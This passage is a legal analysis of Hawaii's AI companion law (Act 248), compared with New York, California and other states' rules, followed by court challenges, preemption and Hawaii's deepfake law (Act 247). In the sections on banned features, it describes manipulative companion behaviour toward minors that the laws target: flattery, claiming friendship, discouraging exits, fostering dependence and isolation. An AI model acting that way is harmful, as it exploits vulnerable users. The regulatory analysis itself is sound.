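- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
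- present outputs as the companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user or agree too readily;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked;
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before;
- deceive minors about the companion's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
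- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults or professionals;
- put engagement ahead of the companion's safety guardrails;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

A chatbot that followed these limits would hardly seem like a companion to a teenager. It couldn't call itself the teenager's friend or even say "I love that song too," because that is framed as a personal opinion. The ban on describing sexually explicit conduct also covers written stories, which Hawaii's rule on visual material does not.

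Two of the three behaviors that define an AI companion in Hawaii, asking unprompted emotional questions and using memory to personalize the conversation, closely match two of the banned features. A separate product for minors without those features might fall outside Act 248. An operator shouldn't count on that if the same system still has both features for adults.

New York's law also covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because it applies to any generative AI system that responds to users in an ongoing, adaptive way in ordinary language. Customer-service and technical tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, but a company's internal tools are exempt even if they can.

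Under the law, an operator can't give anyone the 12 features until it has used a permitted method to determine that the person isn't a "covered minor", defined as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. An adult who skips the age check therefore gets the restricted version too, even though actual knowledge sounds like a weaker standard than Hawaii's "reasonable certainty".

Until the state's own age-check regulations take effect, the operator may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information collected for a check immediately after the check, unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

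Operators had about nine weeks between the signing and the January 1, 2027 start date. LaCasse called this a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and courts can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a company could also have to shut down its chatbot.

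Operators of social and gaming platforms should also check New York's Safe by Design Act, which Common Sense Media says will prevent certain platforms from including AI companions by default. The act could affect, for example, a chatbot pinned to the top of every teenager's chat list.

### Different tests for the same mistake

State laws also differ in how much an operator must do to prevent a harmful reply. Suppose a 14-year-old boy spends an hour persuading a companion to act like a girlfriend and tell him he needs nobody else. The operator had tested for this and blocked 99% of such attempts, but this one succeeded.

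| State | Main question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Did the reply discourage him from leaving the chat? | No violation unless it did |
| California, from July 2027 | Did the operator take reasonable measures? | The operator has a good defense |
| Colorado | Did the operator take reasonable measures against simulated dependence? | The operator has a good defense if it documented its tests |
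| Connecticut | Was it foreseeable that the bot was capable of this? | Probably a violation, if the law lists this behavior |
| New York, from January 2027 | Did the feature imply a personal relationship? | Probably a violation |

Under Connecticut's test, a record showing that 1% of attempts succeeded would show that the operator knew what the bot could do, though the same record would help the operator in Colorado. Most language models will occasionally break their rules when users push them to, so an operator that takes Connecticut's test literally may decide not to offer the companion to minors there. Connecticut's law also bars offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of providing mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

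Colorado's proposed rules would make its own legal standards more predictable. The state's attorney general released them on August 11 and asked for comments by October 26. Under the state's Chatbot Safety Act, an operator must take "technically feasible" measures against specified sexual content but only "reasonable" measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a minor from real-world support. The proposed rules treat these as separate standards. For both, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked, along with the operator's testing.

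Colorado's law also requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors could reach features that generate sexually explicit content. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy Colorado and California, which would remove one reason to build a separate system for each state.

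The states also differ on private suits. In California, anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law adds a separate claim for a child who suffers actual harm, but emotional injury must amount to serious distress and financial loss must exceed $1,000.

Oregon probably also allows private suits. Transformer's report on the six bills resembling Oregon's law listed limits on who could sue among the changes that favored companies. Orrick's overview, which covers Washington, lists private suits first among five trends for chatbot operators. An operator should plan for suits in Oregon and Washington unless its lawyers find otherwise.

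### Where Hawaii is stricter and where it is weaker

Hawaii is the only one of the 12 states whose law doesn't list exemptions for business or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues. This makes little practical difference because the law's definition already excludes most business bots.

Hawaii's hourly reminder is stricter than the three-hour rules now in force in California and New York, but operators can avoid it by using a persistent disclaimer. Washington and Connecticut also set a one-hour interval for minors.

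SB 243 also has almost the same requirement as Hawaii's law for evidence-based measurement of suicide risk. Hawaii's law is stricter about how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, because Adam's Law requires only reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from discouraging breaks.

By July 2027, a company that meets the California and New York rules will have to do little more to comply in Hawaii. Because Act 248 took effect immediately, Hawaii was early to regulate AI companions, but that advantage will mostly disappear in 2027. The law's weaknesses will remain, since it does not require age checks, limit romance or emotional dependency, or allow private suits.

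### One app for Hawaii, California and New York

Suppose a company has a companion app called Milo, which adults and teenagers use on phones and in web browsers. The company wants one product that complies with all three states' laws as they will stand on July 1, 2027, so it adopts the strictest rule on each point.

| Point | Strictest rule | What Milo does |
|---|---|---|
| Age | New York and California | Checks age first, and gives unchecked users the minors' version |
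| Notice to adults | New York | States that it isn't human at the start and every three hours |
| Notice to minors | Hawaii, with California's wording rule | Shows a persistent disclaimer in simple language, and a break reminder every hour |
| Minors' time | California | Stops after one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Minors' relationship with Milo | New York | Has no friendship, romance, feelings or personal opinions |
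| Minors' memory | New York | Uses no personal information from earlier sessions |
| Minors' rewards and exits | Hawaii | Gives no surprise rewards and sends a fixed goodbye |
| Sexual content for minors | New York | Blocks explicit text as well as images |
| Suicide and self-harm | All three | Detects risk with a tested method, refers users of any age, and publishes the protocol |
| Imminent danger to a minor | California | Shows a button that connects directly to 988 |
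| Health care claims | Hawaii for adults, California for minors | Never claims to provide professional mental health care, and doesn't diagnose or treat minors |
| Violence | Hawaii | Takes reasonable measures against encouraging serious injury, for users of any age |
| Parents | California | Offers linked accounts and promotes the controls |
| New releases | California | Assesses risks to children before each major update |

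Milo adds the hourly reminder to the disclaimer because California also requires usage reminders and a notice that the operator repeats during long conversations. The reminder suits California's one-hour limit because the message that ends a session can also suggest a break.

The 15-year-old in the earlier example chatted from 7:00 to 10:20 pm. Milo would instead end the session at 8:00. California's law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session can begin, but the daily limit would stop the conversation after one more hour of chatting. If a parent removed both limits, Milo would send reminders at 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00, as under Hawaii's timed rule.

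When a child is in imminent danger, California lets the operator either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The crisis line avoids alerting a parent who may be dangerous to the child, and the same crisis-line button can serve adults. But if the operator learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

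Adults would notice little change apart from the age check and a few more notices. For minors, Milo would become a plain chatbot that can help with homework or write a story but can't be anyone's friend. Whether that is worth offering is a business decision, and the penalties are part of it. If an error affected 2,000 minors in a single state and a court counted one violation per minor, the company could owe:

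- in Hawaii, $1 million to $20 million;
- in California, up to $10 million for negligence, or $30 million if the violation was intentional;
- in New York, up to $50 million.

### What can't be merged

The state laws conflict most clearly over memory. California requires parental controls that can change each default, including the one that turns memory off. New York's ban has no exception for parental consent, so Milo would break New York's rule if it let parents switch memory fully on. But if Milo locks memory off for every minor, California could object that parents can't adjust it.

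A switch that restores only impersonal memory, such as the plot of a story the teenager is writing, might satisfy both states' laws. But a California parent could complain that it changes only part of the setting. It is safer to offer the full switch in California and leave it out in New York, so Milo has to know where each minor is.

Crisis information is harder to handle. Suppose a 16-year-old in Brooklyn tells Milo about a suicide plan, closes the app and returns the next day. Under a good protocol, Milo would take the first conversation into account. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed for a child's safety, but New York's ban on using a minor's mental health information from earlier sessions does not.

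The company could keep the alert in a separate safety system that makes the 988 button appear sooner, without feeding the earlier conversation into Milo's replies. It could argue that this system isn't one of the companion's features. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law and should use them to settle this question, because a cautious company might otherwise discard information that could save a life.

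Reports also have to stay separate. SB 243 requires an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning July 1, 2027, with the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year. The first California report will cover 2026, a year earlier than Hawaii's first report. One log can supply both counts, but a company that doesn't start it until 2027 won't have accurate 2026 figures for California.

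The states' laws also differ on who is responsible. A company that resells Milo unchanged probably isn't an operator in Hawaii, but in California making a companion available is enough to be an operator, and New York's new law covers anyone who provides a companion. The reseller and Milo's maker therefore need a contract that specifies who checks ages, keeps the logs and answers to each state.

### A separate version for each state

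A separate version for each state would let the company give users everything their state allows. Teenagers in Hawaii could keep a companion with a personality and a memory, and adults there could skip the age check. If a court blocked a rule, the company could drop it without redesigning the whole app.

But a company that offers different versions in different states has to know where each user is. New York's law applies to people who are physically in the state, so if a teenager from Honolulu visited Manhattan, the companion would stop claiming to know them, then start acting like a friend again when they flew home. A child attached to the companion might find the change upsetting. Location data can also be wrong, and users can disguise it, so the company would sometimes apply the wrong state's rules.

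Testing would also cost more. With one version for adults and one for minors in each state, the company would have six versions for three states and 24 for all 12, compared with two for a merged app. It would need to repeat its safety tests on every version whenever the model changed. A large company might manage this, but a start-up probably couldn't.

Most companies would do best to build one version for adults and one for minors, with a few state-specific settings for the parental memory switch, required warnings and reports. Both versions should follow the strictest rules among all the states the company serves, not just these three. Washington, for example, requires operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults.

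Some companies will find it simpler to exclude minors. California would then require only the age check, a published description of how it works, and SB 243's duties toward all users. New York's ban wouldn't restrict what verified adults receive, and Hawaii's duties toward known minors would rarely apply. But any minor who gets past the age check reaches the adult companion, with its romance, memory and emotional questions. Milo would still need to watch for remarks such as "I'm 13" and stop the companion from replying as it would to an adult.

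## Judging whether the law would survive a court challenge or federal preemption

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block Act 248 or any other state's companion chatbot law. The technology industry has instead challenged other online child-safety laws. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the trade association NetChoice sued New York and Vermont in November.

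The most similar case about AI output is in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court in July 2026. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that the judge asked why a company claiming urgency had waited three months. The judge later refused to block the ban because the balance of harms favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That ruling doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional, but an operator that now asked for an emergency order against Act 248 would face the same question about delay.

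A challenger would also have to decide how much of the Act to attack. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 US Supreme Court decision, a company asking a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds must address the law's full range of uses and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court faulted the challengers for not bringing narrower claims. The burden is heavy. In June, a Florida judge called that state's social media law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial, Techdirt reported. An operator would probably do better to challenge one duty as it applies to its own product.

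### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If the First Amendment doesn't protect what a chatbot writes, most free-speech objections to the Act fail. The best-known ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to protected media such as video games, but in Conway's view it hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News quotes her order. (An LLM is a large language model.)

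Conway did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to the Free Speech Center. She also separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and allowed product liability claims only over the design, such as the lack of age checks. That distinction would help Hawaii defend the law's design requirements, such as tools for parents.

Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, rejected both parts of this reasoning. He argued that strings of words are speech by definition, so a court can only ask who the speaker is. He also thought that nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what it says. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling. An Illinois court had already dismissed similar claims against the game platform Roblox, reasoning that calling the game "addictive" just meant it was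 engaging.

There is also a practical argument for protecting chatbot output. A source in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* said that without protection, a government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or marriage. That is a good reason to hold that chatbot output has some protection, but it doesn't mean every limit on a chatbot is unconstitutional.

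Because the parties settled, Conway never returned to the question. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, courts had still given no definitive answer by July 2026. Later that month, in *Starbuck v. Google*, a Delaware judge let an activist pursue defamation claims over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and deferred the new questions about AI. In Florida, a widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

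Hawaii would be unwise to rely on *Garcia*, which is a tentative ruling by one trial judge in another part of the country. If a court decides that chatbot output is protected speech, the outcome will depend on how each duty affects that speech.

| Type of rule | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Requires a factual, uncontroversial statement about a product | The statement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
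| Bans false or misleading commercial claims | Little, because the First Amendment doesn't protect them |
| Restricts truthful commercial claims | The rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary |
| Restricts speech because of its message | The rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means (strict scrutiny) |
| Affects speech regardless of its message | The rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to (intermediate scrutiny) |

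### The AI notice and other required messages

The AI notice fits the most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). No operator disputes the fact that its companion is AI, and the general notice applies only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The notice for known minors is slightly harder to defend because it applies even when nobody would mistake the companion for a person, as with a cartoon dragon. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii, has accepted reasons for such disclosures other than preventing deception.

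A challenger would cite the lawsuits over warning labels on social media. A federal court blocked a Colorado label for minors in 2025, and an appeal followed, according to NetChoice's complaint against a similar Minnesota law. NetChoice has since challenged labels in California (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It argues that a state can't make a company deliver the state's message.

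The comparison with Act 248 is weak because those labels make companies repeat disputed claims that their products harm mental health, while Hawaii's notice only identifies the product as AI.

The hourly break reminder is more vulnerable to a challenge because "take a break" is advice rather than a fact. CCIA told legislators that such notices are ineffective and can backfire through "notice fatigue", and TikTok's results would support that argument in court. But an operator can use a persistent disclaimer instead of the reminder, so the Act doesn't force anyone to give the advice.

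The crisis referral is also a required message. The suit against Minnesota's law also challenges its requirement that platforms show crisis resources to all users (Brown, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning law faces First Amendment suit*). FIRE, a free-speech group, likens New York's AI notices and crisis protocols to social media laws that courts have blocked. Hawaii's requirement is easier to defend than Minnesota's because it applies only when a user raises suicide or self-harm and lets the operator choose the words.

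The annual report requirement carries some legal risk because of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Hawaii's report must include a count and protocols on suicide, which is a much less contested subject.

### Therapy claims and encouragement of violence

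The ban on claiming to provide professional mental health care is likely to survive a challenge when the claim is false and the companion is a commercial product. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed a deceptive-practices claim to proceed that relied partly on characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thought the labels sounded more like gameplay than marketing, and Character.AI makes the same argument in Pennsylvania.

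The weak point is that the Act has no exception for true claims. The state would have to explain why it couldn't ban only false ones, which would be difficult. Characters in obvious fiction could raise a similar problem if a court read the ban as covering them.

Hawaii's ban on posing as a clinician doesn't restrict therapeutic conversation itself, which helps the state. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors and treated talk therapy as speech. After that decision, a rule on what a companion may say to a depressed user would be much more vulnerable than a rule against posing as a clinician.

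The duty to prevent encouragement of serious violence goes beyond what states can normally punish. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Act 248 has neither limit and covers adults. Its best defense is that it requires only reasonable measures, so an operator can still allow fiction and political argument.

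### The limits for known minors

Minors have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state couldn't show that the games caused harm. Bloomberg Government's source for the gender and marriage examples also compared the chatbot suits to *Brown*.

Recent rulings on minors and social media point in different directions:

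- In December 2025, a court blocked Arkansas's Act 901, which NetChoice says would have dictated how services display information. It was one of two Arkansas laws that, according to Grajeda (2025), in *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws*, would bar platforms from promoting addictive behavior and let parents sue over harmful content.
- In February 2026, a judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).
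- In June, the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Techdirt blamed on "moral panic".
- The same month, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but let stand a dashboard for parents (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).
- In August, a California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, ruling that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of their interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

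The duty to provide tools for parents and minors is the safest of Hawaii's four duties. Nebraska's dashboard survived even though it lets parents monitor a child's messages, which is more intrusive than anything Act 248 requires. The Virginia ruling is a bigger problem for California's one-hour default on companion sessions than for Act 248, which doesn't limit anyone's hours.

The rule on unpredictable rewards is also fairly likely to survive a challenge. It restricts when an operator hands out points, not what the companion says, and the California ruling supports treating that kind of design as something other than speech. An operator would argue, as in the Roblox case, that rewards are part of a game's expression.

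The rule against discouraging a minor from leaving is the most open to challenge because it bans speech based on its message, allowing a chatbot to say "Goodbye" but not "Please don't leave, I need you!" A court that applied strict scrutiny would want evidence of harm to minors, but De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies on adults and found only short delays in leaving. The state would also have to explain why it needed an absolute ban when the House draft, like California's new law, required only reasonable measures.

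Hawaii has a good reply because the rule leaves operators free to discuss any subject with a minor and restricts only a tactic that serves a company's interest in longer sessions. A court could treat it like a rule against high-pressure selling to children.

Some of the limits on sexual output would be easier to defend than others. States may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, and in 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. Output that urges a child to engage in sexual conduct has even less claim to protection. But the Act's definition of sexually explicit conduct has no exception for serious art or education, so it could cover an image from a respected film that a 17-year-old may lawfully see. Comments about a minor's body aren't obscene either, so the state would have to defend the limit on them as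 a narrow measure against grooming.

### Are the terms too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, but less when a law restricts speech. A judge would also want more clarity from Act 248 because its penalties are uncapped.

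The term **"reasonable certainty"** will probably survive. Courts already use it in other contexts, such as requiring businesses to prove lost profits with reasonable certainty. It also protects operators by excluding cases where they only suspected that a user was a minor. The term is hard to apply because it's unclear how high an age-prediction score must be, but many valid legal standards are also hard to apply.

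An operator can fairly complain that the Act sets no minimum accuracy for "evidence-based methods" and that the state has issued no guidance. But an operator that uses a published, tested method has little reason to worry about the term, and one that uses no method clearly violates the duty. The state could remove most of the doubt by publishing examples of acceptable methods.

The "discourage disengagement" rule clearly covers a companion that begs a child to stay, and a company that sends such messages can't avoid the rule by pointing to harder cases. But an operator can't be sure whether a lonely-sounding notification counts, and it can't rely on having made a reasonable effort to comply. The phrase "emotion-based questions" in the Act's definition of a companion is similarly unclear.

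### Does Section 230 protect the companion's own words?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. For example, Brown explains in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that if a user posts a libel on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta isn't. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, says it doesn't protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker.

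That is the better reading for AI companions. Under Section 230, anyone who creates or develops content "in whole or in part" is a provider of that content, and an operator builds the system that writes the replies. Boies Schiller Flexner makes the same point about language models in general. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision, a California federal court raised the possibility that platforms could lose Section 230 protection for advertising that their own AI tools produce, according to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. By July, courts had become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

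The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that the shield can extend to generative AI, citing cases that treat algorithms as a neutral "pipe" for other people's content. Reason reports that Goldman has suggested courts might see the model and the user as co-creators of a reply. But a co-creator is still responsible "in part", so that theory doesn't obviously help an operator.

Operators have a stronger argument about characters that users write. If a user describes a character as "Doctor of psychiatry", that description is the user's content, and Section 230 may protect the platform that displays it. But if the platform's model then invents a license number, the platform has helped create the claim. A start-up could argue that its model supplier provided the content, but the start-up's own persona and memory features shape what the model writes.

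Section 230 is even less relevant to the rest of the Act because operators themselves create the notices, crisis protocols, rewards and parental tools.

### One state's rules for a national product

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read it to limit state laws that burden that commerce. CCIA complained that state AI laws would impose conflicting duties on companies that operate nationally. If a company finds it cheaper to build one product for the whole country, Hawaii's rules could affect a teenager in Ohio.

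That effect alone probably would not invalidate the Act. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state, even though it changed how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. Act 248 treats local and mainland companies alike. An operator can comply with both the Act and stricter laws, or offer a separate version in Hawaii.

The state could still lose a case by applying the Act too broadly, because its text doesn't limit its duties to users in Hawaii. If the attorney general sought penalties for 20,000 missed reminders and most of the minors lived in other states, the operator would have a strong objection. The state can avoid that problem by counting only violations that affect people in Hawaii.

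### The executive order and the Justice Department

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

Only Congress or a federal court can override a state law, as the law firm Baker Botts points out; an executive order can't. The order also asked for a national framework that would replace many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. Baker Botts expects this exemption to protect the core of most chatbot bills, but is less certain about laws that cover users of all ages.

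Act 248's duties toward known minors fit the exemption, but its notice for adults and much of its crisis section are general consumer protection. The exemption is also limited because it appears in the request for legislation and doesn't expressly bind the Justice Department's task force.

The department has already joined one lawsuit against a state, siding with xAI, which sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over a law on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. xAI argued that the law would force changes to its chatbot's answers. A court order froze enforcement before any ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The department doesn't appear to have challenged a companion chatbot law, and making Hawaii's the first would be awkward for an administration that has asked Congress to leave child-safety laws in place.

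### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal bills on preemption or companion chatbots appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Draft released June 4, 2026 |
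| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in spring 2026 |
| SAFE Bots Act, part of the KIDS Act | Require AI disclosure, breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards | House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in early 2026 |

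The Great American AI Act might not affect Act 248 even if it passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would preempt state laws "related to AI development" for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Act 248 regulates companions offered to the public and protects the developers of underlying models, so Hawaii could argue that its law concerns use rather than development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

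The Senate draft could be a greater threat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as overriding state AI laws without the same limit to development. Its effect on Hawaii's law would depend on whether the final text exempted child safety.

The chatbot bills could matter more because they regulate the same subject as Act 248. The GUARD Act's ban, described in ABA Journal, would make most of Act 248's duties toward minors redundant. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the bill could also preempt state laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the SAFE Bots Act would set a federal standard close to what many states already require. If Congress barred states from going beyond that standard, Hawaii would lose its hourly reminder and perhaps its rule on discouraging users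 from leaving.

Broad preemption has little support in Congress so far. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and 36 attorneys general have warned against preemption. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's broader risks before the November elections.

### Which duties are safest, and what severability would save

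These ratings assume that courts treat chatbot output as protected speech. If they don't, most of the free-speech risks disappear.

| Duty | Main weakness | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for minors and parents | None serious | Low |
| AI notice, for adults and minors | The optional break reminder contains advice | Low |
| Crisis protocol and referral | Requires a message | Low |
| Not seeming human in a crisis | None serious | Low |
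| Ban on unpredictable rewards | Could count as part of a game's expression | Low |
| Annual report | Requires companies to describe their content policies | Low to medium |
| Evidence-based measurement | No minimum standard | Medium |
| Ban on therapy claims | Covers true claims | Low for false claims, high for true ones |
| Limits on sexual output | No exception for serious works | Low for urging sexual conduct, medium for the rest |
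| Measures against encouraging violence | Covers more than incitement | Medium |
| Ban on discouraging exits | Targets a message, with unclear limits and no allowance for reasonable efforts | High |

Federal preemption could affect different duties than a court challenge would. A federal law that spared only child-safety rules could override the AI notice for adults, even though that notice is among the easiest duties to defend in court. The same law would probably spare the ban on discouraging exits, which is the hardest to defend.

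Section 4 of the Act is a severability clause. If a court invalidates a provision or application, the rest stays in force as long as it can work alone, as most of the duties can. A court could strike the ban on discouraging exits without affecting the sexual content limits, or block the therapy rule only as it applies to true claims. If a court struck the "reasonable certainty" standard, the duties toward minors could still apply to operators with actual knowledge, although far more companies could then claim ignorance. If it struck the break reminder, the persistent disclaimer would remain.

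The clause couldn't save the Act if a court found the definition of an AI companion too vague to enforce. Every duty uses that term, and a judge can't write a new definition for the legislature. To reduce that risk, the state could bring its first case against an app that plainly meets the definition.

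## Suing over an unauthorized deepfake under Act 247

Act 247 lets people sue when someone publishes a realistic AI imitation of them (a deepfake) without their permission. It began as House Bill 2137 and took effect on July 14, 2026, the same day as Act 248. Unlike Act 248, which bars private suits, Act 247 relies mainly on injured people to enforce it. It covers anyone who publishes a deepfake, including a business rival or a former partner, not just AI companies.

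Under the text that the Hawaii State Legislature enacted, a plaintiff can win by showing that:

1. the defendant knowingly published a realistic digital imitation of an identifiable person;
2. that person had not given express written consent;
3. the imitation appeared in connection with an advertisement, caused harm, or helped someone commit fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime; and
4. no exemption applies.

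Act 247 lists the absence of an exemption among the conditions for suing, so a court might require the plaintiff to prove that no exemption applies, even though defendants usually have to prove that an exemption protects them.

### What counts as a realistic imitation

"Realistic" means "so lifelike that a reasonable person would believe" the voice, face or likeness is authentic. A cartoon of the governor would not meet that definition. A convincing video with a small "made with AI" label probably would, because the definition concerns how lifelike the imitation is. If the label were large and obvious, the publisher could argue that no reasonable person would believe the video was authentic.

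The imitation must also be AI-generated and portray a particular person "in a sound recording or audiovisual work" in which they did not perform or appear. These requirements exclude a video edited without AI and appear to exclude text, such as messages a companion writes in a singer's style. A companion that speaks in the singer's cloned voice might be covered, but a court would have to decide whether a live conversation is a "sound recording".

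The biggest uncertainty is whether Act 247 covers still photographs. A photograph is not normally an audiovisual work, which federal copyright law defines as a series of related images. An earlier Senate draft covered any AI-generated depiction of a person's face. The Motion Picture Association then asked for the narrower wording, which the Hawaii Senate Committees on Commerce and Consumer Protection and Judiciary's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3740* (2026) lists among the committees' changes.

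A doctor whose fake photograph appears on a bus could still argue that the Act applies, because another clause protects newspapers, magazines and "transit advertisements" that carry other people's deepfakes. They would rarely need that protection if the Act didn't cover still images. A plaintiff suing over a fake photograph should also sue under Hawaii's older publicity-rights law, which doesn't depend on the Act's definition.

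### Publication, consent and harm

To "publish" means to display, present or release something to the public, or to cause someone else to do so. Making a deepfake and keeping it, or sending it privately to one person, is therefore not a violation. An early House draft also covered anyone who created or distributed an imitation, but the Hawaii House Committee on Consumer Protection & Commerce deleted both verbs (*Stand. Com. Rep. No. 689-26*, 2026).

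That deletion matters most in cases of sexual blackmail, because Act 247 gives a victim no claim until the abuser shows the images to the public. Imua Alliance told senators in April that abusers increasingly create or threaten to create fake sexual images to control their victims. It supported the bill as a ban on creating or distributing such images, although the House committee had removed those words six weeks earlier.

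Consent must be in writing. An earlier Senate draft made publishers liable only if they knew that consent was missing. The Hawaii State Commission on the Status of Women warned that this could create a loophole, and the Senate removed the requirement. A publisher who wrongly assumed that an advertising agency had obtained permission will therefore have trouble using that mistake as a defense.

"Harm" includes reputational injury, financial loss, emotional distress and the misappropriation of someone's identity for commercial gain. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove any of these if the imitation appeared in connection with an advertisement. The Act defines an advertisement as a message whose primary purpose is to promote a product, service or commercial transaction, so an appeal to vote for a candidate doesn't qualify.

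### The exemptions

The Act exempts AI-generated or AI-altered content that is:

- parody, satire, commentary, criticism, scholarship, or political or educational expression;
- news reporting that uses the content to illustrate a story;
- a portrayal of a person as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even if it is partly fictional;
- an advertisement for any of these works, provided the imitation is relevant to the work's subject.

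The exemptions broadened as the bill moved through the legislature. The first amended House draft exempted parody and political expression only if the content carried a label and its publisher could not reasonably foresee that it would deceive anyone. The final Act has neither condition. Someone who makes a convincing fake of a candidate confessing to bribery can therefore claim the exemption for political expression, even if they meant to fool voters. A person accused of harassment can call a cruel video satire, and a court will have to decide whether it is.

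The Motion Picture Association obtained the exemptions for biographical works and their advertising. The exemptions let a studio recreate a real senator in a film about that senator. They don't clearly protect a studio that gives a dead actor a new fictional role, because the actor would not be appearing as themselves.

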